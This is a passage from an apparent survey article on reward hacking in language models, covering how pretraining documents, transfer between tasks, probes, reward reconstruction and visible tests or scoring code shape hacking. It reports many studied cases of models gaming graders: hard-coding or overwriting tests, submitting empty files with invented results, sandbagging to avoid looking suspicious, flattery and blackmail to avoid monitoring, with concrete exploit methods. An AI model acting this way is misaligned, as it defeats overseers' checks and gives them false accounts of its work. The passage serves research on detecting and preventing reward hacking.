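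They failed on loans because the classifier's rule was unusual. It strongly favoured people with more real-estate loans, so the best response to it put most of its effort there. GPT-5 put almost none there and instead advised people to reduce their debts, earn more and use less of their available credit. This is sensible advice for a typical lender, but it barely changed the classifier's score. When creditworthiness was judged with a more complex model, GPT-5's advice improved it by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the best response to the classifier.

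The models were advising other people, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy uses such knowledge when a reward model scores the policy's own responses. It does suggest which exploits a policy could anticipate. A preference for long or confident answers is easy to guess from what people have written about chatbots. But few people would have guessed that OpenAI's reward signal favoured goblins, so a policy would have to learn that from its scores.

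### Documents about models that cheat

Pretraining text also describes language models themselves, and a policy may come to behave as those descriptions lead it to expect. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a test of this at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of invented documents. In one set, Claude always exploits flaws in its reward when it can, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and exploiting them is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never does this, the environments are secure, and following the user's intent earns the most reward. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, but neither contained an example of a model doing it.

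The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, and then tested them in three ways:

- **Everyday tasks.** The requests slightly encouraged cheating. One asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down reported problems.
- **Political questions.** Users described their background and views before asking a question, and the researchers measured how often the model agreed with them.
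- **Programming problems.** The prompt included the grading code, with comments pointing out that a submitted program could overwrite the test.

In every test, the model had a scratchpad to reason in and was told that nobody would monitor the scratchpad. The table shows results on the everyday tasks for XL, the largest model in Anthropic's experimental series, and for a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model. Neither model had any further training after the documents.

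| | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, responses that hack | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, responses that hack | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two smaller models were exceptions. The documents about a cheating Claude didn't increase hacking in the L model, and the researchers don't know why. The documents about an honest Claude didn't reduce hacking in the S model, perhaps because S often failed to stay on task.

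To run all three tests, the researchers gave the Haiku models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. After this training, the documents about cheating also increased deception and agreement with users' politics. Overwriting the test remained very rare. The model trained on the documents about cheating tried it on 0.09% of problems and succeeded on 0.03%. The model without documents tried it on 0.02% and the model trained on documents about an honest Claude on 0.01%, and neither succeeded.

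More realistic training removed the worst effects. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour each reduced attempts to overwrite the test to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except for a small rise in one version of the reinforcement learning. Some smaller effects on everyday tasks and political questions remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, while fine-tuning trains it on responses from another source.

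A follow-up experiment suggests that later training can hide an effect without removing it. The researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful until the models showed almost no reasoning about reward, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest and hacking solutions. Every model hacked more, but those that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

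Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They used 92 million tokens of documents about an honest Claude and 150 million about a cheating one, and trained on each set three times at the end of pretraining. In ordinary pretraining text, mentions of reward hacking are far rarer and are scattered among other topics. The unequal sizes of the two sets probably mattered little, because most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. The extra training made the models somewhat less capable.

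Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether such documents affect what a model later learns from its rewards. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs. With the documents, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Runs without them began hacking later and less reliably, but hacking eventually reached nearly 100% in successful runs of both kinds.

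The documents also led the model to defend hacking in debates and judge its own hacks more favourably. Learning to hack makes some models behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring. Jose and Stastny had hoped that a model which thought hacking was acceptable would avoid this. Despite the model's apparent belief, runs with the documents scored higher on a combined measure of such behaviour (0.37 to 0.55) than runs without them (0.25 to 0.36). A sentence in the training prompt stating that hacking was acceptable did prevent bad behaviour from spreading beyond hacking, though Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit from such prompts in other models.

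Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because pretraining had already linked hacking with bad behaviour, and a few hundred million tokens couldn't undo the link. Documents that created a new link worked better. After training on documents that linked hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, the model gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to hack. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, so larger or better-designed sets of documents might do more.

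### From one gameable task to others

If pretraining links different kinds of cheating, rewarding one kind should make others more common. Researchers first tested this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and four sets of questions on which dishonest or flattering answers earned a higher reward. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every question five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers with the highest reward. They then tested it on four new sets of questions, where it chose the answer that exploited the reward 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on whether an email assistant would hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on whether the model would choose a program that only copied the expected outputs. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer.

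Later work has found transfer between less similar tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), rewarding a model for gaming programming tests raised its rate of flattering answers from 36.2% to 58.7%, and rewarding flattery raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming problems, though less often on harder ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained to have a good character still hacked on tasks they hadn't seen after reinforcement learning on gameable programming tasks.

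It is uncertain how far the effect spreads. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, without documents about hacking. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour changed little except where success or reward was fairly easy to get. Documents or demonstrations may therefore explain some of the wider effects in other experiments.

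Through transfer, a policy can exploit a hidden reward model before any of that model's scores have reinforced the exploit. For example, a policy that has earned reward by flattering users may try to please a new grader on its first attempt. This will succeed if the new grader has similar weaknesses, whether or not the policy can predict its scores.

### Disposition or knowledge

A change in the model's disposition during training would explain most of these results more simply than knowledge of a grader. A model that has read many descriptions of a cheating Claude may cheat because the character in those documents cheats. Changing the grader would help distinguish the two explanations. If the grader started penalising flattery, a policy disposed to flatter would continue until training weakened the habit, while a policy acting on knowledge of the grader could stop as soon as it learned of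 the change.

Several findings support disposition, rather than knowledge of the grader, as the explanation. Training on Hu and colleagues' documents made models agree more with users' political views, although the questions didn't mention a grader or reward. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the prompts described the available exploits even to models that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the documents probably sped up hacking more by making it seem acceptable than by revealing how to do it. Random rewards also change a policy's behaviour, even when it has no information about what earns reward.

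But in one of Hu and colleagues' results, the XL model hacked less after reading about an honest Claude, even though it reasoned about reward more than four times as often. We would expect this if the model had come to believe that following the user's intent earns the most reward. However, the documents also stated that Claude never hacks, so a change in disposition could also have caused the drop. Both sets of documents made claims about Claude's character and about its graders, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two kinds of claims.

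A better test would vary only what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues came close to this in their experiment on o3. The late version of the model usually broke its promise after one set of documents and usually kept it after the other, which a general disposition to cheat can't explain. The earlier version's behavior depended much less on which set it saw. Documents may therefore be enough to give a model beliefs about its grader, and reinforcement learning may make it more likely to act on them.

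## Whether a trained policy represents its reward model

A policy can learn to flatter users without predicting what its reward model will score highly. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces such predictions, and about whether a policy that makes them will act on them.

### Two accounts of what reward does

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward changes a policy without becoming something the policy pursues. Suppose a developer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is then processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens computations that recognise rubbish and move it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a computation about the button. Turner thinks an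 agent could come to pursue reward, most directly if it was already making decisions in order to get reward and training reinforced those decisions.

Ringer reaches a similar view in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), because the policy never sees its score in the training loop. Ringer compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit. This kind of selection can't distinguish between two rules that lead to the same behaviour. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

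Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing policies that aim at it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward.

Cotra defends the opposite view in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a very capable model that learns from human feedback on many kinds of tasks. It would come to understand its evaluators well, partly because their ratings reflect what they believe and overlook, and partly because its tasks would include machine learning research. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Whenever the evaluators are wrong, a model that predicts their judgement gets more reward than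 one that answers honestly. An honest model can at best get the same reward, and only if training contains no case in which the model could see that dishonesty would get more.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that pursuing reward is a simple goal that applies everywhere. A habit of hard-coding test answers earns reward only in some programming tasks, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it. But other general goals, such as a wish to be deployed, could fit training just as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly notes that each side of the debate can argue that its predicted motivation leads to behaviour that training favours, so high reward in training can't show which side is right.

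The debate is about both what a policy represents and what motivates it. By Turner's definition, an agent can be a "reward optimizer" without representing reward explicitly. A policy could also predict its reward model's scores accurately without being motivated by them. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

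Turner's argument is also less secure for language models than for robots. Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change the agent's initial computations in ways the essay hadn't analysed. The pretraining text discusses rewards and graders, so the model may already have computations about them that training can reinforce.

Suppose a reward model overrates confident answers and a policy trained on it has become more confident. If the policy has explicit knowledge of this preference, it should be able to predict which of two unfamiliar answers will score higher, even if it would write neither. It should also be able to exploit a related flaw that has never earned it any reward. And if it learns that a new grader penalises confidence, it should become less confident before it receives any new scores. A policy that has only learned to sound confident might pass some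 versions of these tests, so whether a pass is evidence of explicit knowledge depends on the details of the experiment.

### Reading expected reward from activations

One way to look for predictions is to train a probe, a small model that estimates some quantity from a network's internal activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4, so the researchers knew exactly how much each word contributed. They trained probes on the five layers that had changed most and compared the probes' estimates with the list.

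| Model | Rank correlation with the true ratings | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.04 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.09 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.02 | 76% | 84% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe ordered the words perfectly. Only the correlation of 0.09 was statistically distinguishable from zero. The low correlations are hard to reconcile with the other columns, because getting most signs right should put many words in the right order, unless nearly all the words had the same sign. In any case, the researchers had supplied the signs when they trained the probes. The probes were more accurate for words that the policy often produced, which we would expect if a policy learns mainly about responses it has sampled. But language models may represent common words better for other reasons.

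Marks and colleagues got much better results on a simpler task. They used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train some models to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic. Probes then identified, with at least 99.8% accuracy, which texts the training favoured.

That figure is probably weak evidence of what the models learned from feedback. A language model's activations are likely to differ between toxic and harmless text even if neither has been rewarded. The researchers reversed the labels for the models they had trained to be toxic, so a probe that detected toxicity would succeed on both kinds of model. Their baseline, a probe with random weights, doesn't rule this out. A better control would train the same probe on each model as it was before the feedback. Another would take the probe from a harmless model and apply it, without new labels, to the toxic model with the same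 starting point. Its predictions should reverse if it detects expected reward and stay the same if it detects toxicity.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a reasoning problem correctly. The probes worked nearly as well with fewer than 1% of the units in a layer as with all of them. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one layer of a Qwen model lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Zeroing random units lowered it by less than one percentage point. In a separate comparison, zeroing the important units hurt reasoning but had little effect on factual recall.

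Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose overlap with units that have unusually large activations. Removing such units could damage reasoning whatever they represent. Even if the units predict success, they may not represent the reward model, because the reward in these experiments was whether the answer was correct. A model that can estimate how likely it is to be right can predict the score of any accurate grader without any information about the grader.

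A faulty judge would distinguish units that represent expected reward from units that represent correctness. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, some judges accepted "{" as a correct answer. After a policy is trained against such a judge, its expected-reward units should respond to "{" as they do to a good answer, while its correctness units should not.

### Reconstructing the reward from outside

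The ratio between an optimal policy's probabilities and those of its starting policy contains the reward. Researchers can recover much of it even when they see only samples from each policy. The method of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. For each prompt they mixed one response from the trained policy with several from the starting policy, and trained a new network to pick out the trained policy's response. If the trained policy is optimal, the right probability for each response yᵢ in the set is

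P(yᵢ came from the trained policy) = e^(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σ e^(r(yⱼ)/β), summed over the set

because Z and the starting probabilities cancel. In the earlier example with scores of 1 and 2 and β = 1, a set containing one of each response gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one came from the trained policy. A network that learns these probabilities has to learn the differences in reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on policies trained against five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs. When the researchers trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 rated them nearly equal to the originals, preferring their responses 46–49% of the time. The reconstruction also helped identify exploits. In a policy biased towards length, it revealed features for elaboration, restatement,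 caveats and padded lists, though this step needed some labelled examples of hacked responses.

These are the most accurate predictions of a hidden reward model's scores in this literature, but a separate network makes them, after seeing thousands of responses from both policies. Similarly, a person could estimate what a dog breeder had selected for by comparing the breed with its ancestors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs knew what the breeder wanted. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that different reward functions can lead to the same policy.

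Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, reconstructed the reward behind two small models that had learned to avoid toxic language. The reconstructions classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward model used in training, so they can't be exact copies of it. Much of the distinction may have come from how the researchers paired the data, with non-toxic responses from the trained model and toxic ones from the starting model. The reconstructions also used the starting model's representations of text, which it had before any reward.

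### Models that describe their own habits

Another approach is to ask the policy. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and found that the models could sometimes describe the behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned to write insecure code and then said its code was insecure. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, even when the others have trained on records of that behaviour.

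Such a model has explicit knowledge of its habit as well as the habit itself. But a policy can know that it writes long answers without knowing whether a reward model prefers them. It might write them because length accompanied something else that raised its scores, or because its update rule favoured long answers.

Training may also instil the self-description along with the behaviour. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced accurate self-descriptions with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, and adding a single fixed direction to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. A shift that simple could make a model both behave recklessly and call itself reckless without observing its own behaviour. The researchers also found separate directions for different tasks, so they saw no sign that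 the model had a general ability to inspect what it had learned.

Researchers could test whether a policy's self-descriptions contain knowledge of the reward by training one policy against a reward model and a second to imitate the first one's responses. If both give the same account of what earns reward, they are probably inferring it from their behaviour.

None of these experiments asked a policy to predict its own reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses. A good test would train two copies of a policy against reward models that differ in one arbitrary preference, such as OpenAI's accidental preference for goblins. Each copy would predict which of two responses its reward model scores higher. Pretraining couldn't explain a difference between the copies' predictions. The copies might pick the response they would be more likely to write, so the test should include pairs in which the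 less likely response scores higher. A policy that gets those pairs right represents something about its reward model beyond its own writing tendencies.

### Exploiting a flaw that never earned reward

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested whether hacking extends to new methods. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, where a model can cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answers. They then gave it programming problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the test results. The model had never seen this trick during training, but used it on 39.6% of problems, averaged over eight runs, compared with 11.5% for the original model. Its rate of honest success hardly changed. The training method was designed to confine hacking to a removable part of the model, and removing that part lowered the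 rate of hard-coding to 9.9%.

This could be a sign that the model had learned to look for weaknesses in graders. But the original model already hard-coded results fairly often, so training may only have made it more willing to cheat. The earlier finding that rewarding one exploit makes others more common is ambiguous in the same way. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a detector trained on flattery recognised padded answers fairly well, and one trained on padded answers recognised flattery, with scores of about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors transferred less well to or from the gaming of programming tests, scoring 0.55 to 0.62. Flattery and test-gaming therefore seem to have little in common in the representations the detector used, although rewarding either one made the other more common. This is some evidence against the policy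 using a single internal model of the grader for both, but the detector may have missed such a model.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats hacking that persists when the task or evaluator changes as a sign that a local trick has become a general strategy. But persistence can also be evidence that the policy doesn't represent what its evaluator rewards, because a policy that did would drop an exploit that the new evaluator doesn't reward.

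The missing control is a task with a flaw that looks exploitable but earns no extra reward. Researchers could give two groups of models the same programming problems with the same visible tests, and truthfully tell one group that only a separate set of hidden tests counts. A model that cheats from habit would hard-code the expected outputs of the visible tests in both groups, while one that uses its beliefs about the grader would do so only in the group where it could raise the reward.

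### Changing what a policy believes about its grader

A policy can also learn from documents about a flaw that it has never exploited. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. But a model that reads that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it only because it assumes that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in their early tests, which couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please even when the researchers had trained it to please a particular group.

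Their solution was the design of the promise-breaking experiment on o3, which sets two authorities against each other. For code, the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B in one set of documents, and the reverse in the other. The documents described only what each authority prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. This avoids the main ambiguity in the documents of Hu and colleagues. The measure of sensitivity to the grader is

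gap = logit(rate of A when the grader prefers A) − logit(rate of A when the grader prefers B)

where logit(p) = log[ p / (1 − p) ]. The logit keeps the measure from shrinking when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. In the promise-breaking experiment, the gap was about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and 0.7 for the earlier one.

The same pattern appeared with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law as training continued. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please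 the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A habit that ignores the grader can't explain these results. The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader, but that difference would also have to explain why the effect grew during training. The experiment is good evidence that some policies represent a grader and act on their beliefs about it, but not that they learn accurate beliefs from their own scores.

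Developers could test both by actually changing the grader. They could retrain the reward model to penalise something it used to favour, tell one copy of the policy about the change, tell another copy nothing, and count how many rollouts each copy needs to adapt. If the informed copy has explicit knowledge of the old preference, it should change the right habit at once, even if it is told only something vague, such as that the reward model's strongest stylistic preference has been reversed.

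Telling a policy about a grader in its prompt is less reliable, because the policy may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated environment. They then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This would test whether the model pursues reward, but a model that doubts the offer might decline it for that reason alone.

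### Reasoning about graders in training

Models also reason about graders unprompted. Højmark and colleagues collected several cases from developers' reports. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its work to match. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model that had obtained the correct answers without permission submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In tests by the evaluator METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. The model designed queries to learn about its scoring rule within a single task, which a policy gradient does not do.

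Written reasoning like this is the most direct evidence that models think about graders, but it may not cause their behavior. Training strengthens every token in a high-scoring response, so remarks about graders could become more common just by appearing alongside good answers. Højmark and colleagues found such remarks in 30–32% of transcripts from two versions of o3 on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, and warn that a model's reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Researchers could test this by editing the remarks, for example changing a guess that the grader checks formatting to a guess that it checks sources, and seeing whether the rest of the response changes to match.

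Evidence from activations avoids some of these problems. A monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easier to hack differently from harder ones, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

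The result for Claude Fable 5 is the strongest evidence against the view that reward shapes a policy without the policy representing what scores it. It doesn't contradict Turner's narrower claim that reward won't become a policy's main goal, and *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) still describes such motivations in current models as somewhat incoherent. A fall in reward could also mean that the intervention damaged the model's general ability. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that honest performance stays the same and that an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not lower reward. Recognising that an environment is easy to hack is also much less than knowing its scoring rule. To count as knowledge of the rule, the representation would have to predict which of several untried hacks will succeed.

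## What changes when the policy can read the scoring rule

Developers sometimes put the scoring rule in a policy's prompt, or leave it in a file the policy can open. The policy is then more like the loan applicant in the standard model, who reads the bank's rule before deciding what to change. Seeing the rule matters most for exploits the policy would almost never produce by chance, because a policy that reads about a flaw can use it on its first attempt.

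### Levels of access

| What the policy gets | What it can do without sampling more scores |
|---|---|
| A score only | Rely on its habits and on expectations from pretraining |
| A score and written feedback | Correct the particular fault that the feedback names |
| The rubric or the tests | Aim at criteria it has never met, or write answers that fit only the tests |
| The full scoring code | Work out what a draft would score, and look for mistakes in the code |
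| The reward model's weights | Score any draft, and calculate which small changes would raise the score |

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that another language model checks one at a time.

Being able to read the scoring rule is different from being able to change it. A model that can edit its tests can pass them without understanding them, so experiments on access need to test reading and editing separately. Many of these experiments also use finished models that no longer learn from their scores. They show what a model does with a rule it can read, which may differ from what it would do after training on thousands of scored attempts.

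### Feedback on what a response missed

A single score doesn't show which criteria a response failed. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy some of this information during training. For each prompt, the policy first wrote a group of responses without seeing the rubric. The researchers then added to the prompt as many as five criteria that these responses had often missed, giving priority to those worth the most points, and the policy tried again. Training reinforced the new responses that scored above the first group's average. It treated them as responses to the original prompt, so that the policy would learn to write them without seeing the criteria. Once showing the criteria stopped raising scores much, the researchers removed them.

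Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.1 before training, 67.2 after training on scores alone and 70.5 after training with feedback. The feedback method generates extra responses, but in a writing comparison with a smaller model, it still scored higher when both methods generated the same number (59.4 against 57.7). On science questions, the smaller model did best when the feedback showed the criteria its own responses had missed, averaging 63.1, compared with 60.5 for the five criteria worth the most points and 59.5 for five random ones.

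Feedback is especially useful for behaviour that the policy rarely produces. For one health question, the rubric required a disclaimer and advice to consult an obstetrician before travelling, and all eight of the untrained model's responses failed this criterion. After 300 steps of training on scores alone, five of eight still failed it, while none failed with feedback.

A disclaimer may be good advice or just an easy way to earn points, and results on a benchmark with a similar rubric don't distinguish between the two. But feedback also beat scores alone on multiple-choice tests, by 3.3 points in medicine and 3.6 in science, and these gains are harder to explain as gaming.

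Feedback can also encourage cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let coding models submit several times and told them which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. On tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, it raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The models could already read the tests, so the extra attempts, rather than the extra information, may explain the increase in cheating.

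### Visible tests and rubrics

ImpossibleBench creates impossible tasks by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. On one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when it could read and edit the tests.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access prevented cheating best in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as by writing code that recognised a particular test and treated it as a special case.

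The near-zero cheating rate partly follows from the design, because a model that can't see a contradictory test can't know which wrong answer the test requires. A model can much more easily guess that a grader rewards flattery or long answers, so hiding a reward model would probably prevent less gaming than hiding tests. Access also wasn't the only factor, since stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on another set of impossible tasks where the tests stayed visible.

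*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a description of some software and visible tests that check its features one at a time, then applies held-out tests that combine the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out results grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but honest mistakes can also make features that work separately fail together, and larger programs leave more room for them.

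These experiments gave models access to tests after training. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) varied access to a rubric during training. They always rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model with the rubric's scores, and changed only how the rubric appeared in the prompt.

| Rubric in the training prompts | Open-ended health questions, scored by rubric | Multiple-choice medical questions |
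|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 61.8 |
| Never | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Always | 36.8 | 57.9 |
| At first, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 63.5 |

Zhou and colleagues think a policy comes to rely on the rubric if it always has one. The low scores in the third row therefore show only that the policy hadn't learned to do without the rubric, not that it gamed it. The method in the last row also varied how much of the rubric it showed to different responses in the same group, so the improvement can't all be credited to the timing of the withdrawal.

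When Hou and colleagues tried that method on their 14-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.9, far below the 67.2 the model reached without ever seeing the rubric. They used different models and training data, and they suggest that a policy doesn't always retain what it learns with the rubric in view once the rubric is removed. Their own method also worked less well when they never withdrew the help, and its writing scores fell by 2.8 points from their peak.

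### The full scoring code

Code can contain mistakes that a summary of the rule would leave out, and a policy that reads the code can find them without trial and error. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, noticed that it never opened the file containing the trained model, and submitted an empty file with plausible invented results. A policy that saw only scores would have had to submit an empty file by chance to discover that the file wasn't checked.

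The best-known comparison comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, which implies at least 30%. RE-Bench is a collection of AI research tasks, and o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but its code retrieved the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated.

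The factor of 43 can't all be due to visibility. RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. It also looked for hacks differently. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores and then examined every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacking. On HCAST, it examined only runs that another language model had flagged. When METR compared the two ways of flagging runs on an older model, each missed hacks that the other caught.

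Thaman's main experiment kept the tasks the same and varied how secure the environment was. In the less secure version, thirteen models could reach the grading scripts and some files with answers, as is often the case in public benchmarks. They exploited this access in 6.5% of runs. In the more secure version, which combined measures such as stricter checks and tamper protection, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). Restricting file access alone reduced exploits by 37%, but some of the restricted files contained answers, so this reduction also reflects the models having fewer answers to copy.

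One of Thaman's results seems to count against keeping the scoring rule secret. Agents worked through chains of up to seven steps, and exploits became much more common in chains of five, where agents first met a step with criteria they couldn't check. Thaman attributes this to agents taking more shortcuts when they can't verify their work. But the increase could also come from the chain being longer, or from its last step, which may be harder. Thaman found separately that all 13 models used more exploits on harder versions of the tasks.

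A brief mention of the scoring code may be enough for a policy to learn to exploit it during training. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model read in its prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solutions, but not that a solution could replace this function with one that always passes. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or about once every four steps at 256 responses per step. In every run, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it used the exploit 79% of the time.

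The researchers also tried prompts that disclosed more. One explained how the function worked, and the model trained with it hacked only about 21% of the time. Another stated that a solution could overwrite the function, and the model trained with that prompt also learned the exploit. They ran each variant only once, so the lower rate may be due to chance. Every prompt for the flawed environment named the function, so the experiment doesn't show how much the name helped.

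### The reward model's gradients

A policy with access to its reward model's weights could score any number of drafts before submitting one. It could also calculate the reward model's gradients exactly, whereas the attackers of image classifiers had to estimate the gradients from queries.

Exploits found in this way are likely to be less fluent than those found by sampling. A policy's exploits are usually fluent because the policy started out producing fluent text, but a search that follows gradients can produce a string of words that no person would accept as an answer. Suppose such a string has 20 tokens and is no more likely under the starting policy than 20 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its probability is then about 10⁻⁹⁴, so sampling would never find it. The KL penalty would also discourage it, since a policy that always produced the string would incur a penalty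 of 216β, compared with 2.4β for an exploit that the starting policy uses 9% of the time. At β = 0.05, the string would have to score 10.7 points more than the common exploit for the optimal policy to use both equally often.

Exploits found by sampling probably also transfer better to other reward models. Reward models give higher scores to long or confident answers partly because labellers prefer them, and other reward models trained on similar comparisons are likely to do the same. An exploit based on gradients may depend on quirks of a single network. Gradients can still be useful across models, since attacks on image classifiers needed many fewer queries when they started from another classifier's gradients. None of the experiments above gave a policy access to the reward model's gradients, so these claims about fluency and transfer are inferred from how the two kinds of search work.

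### Whether the price of opacity carries over

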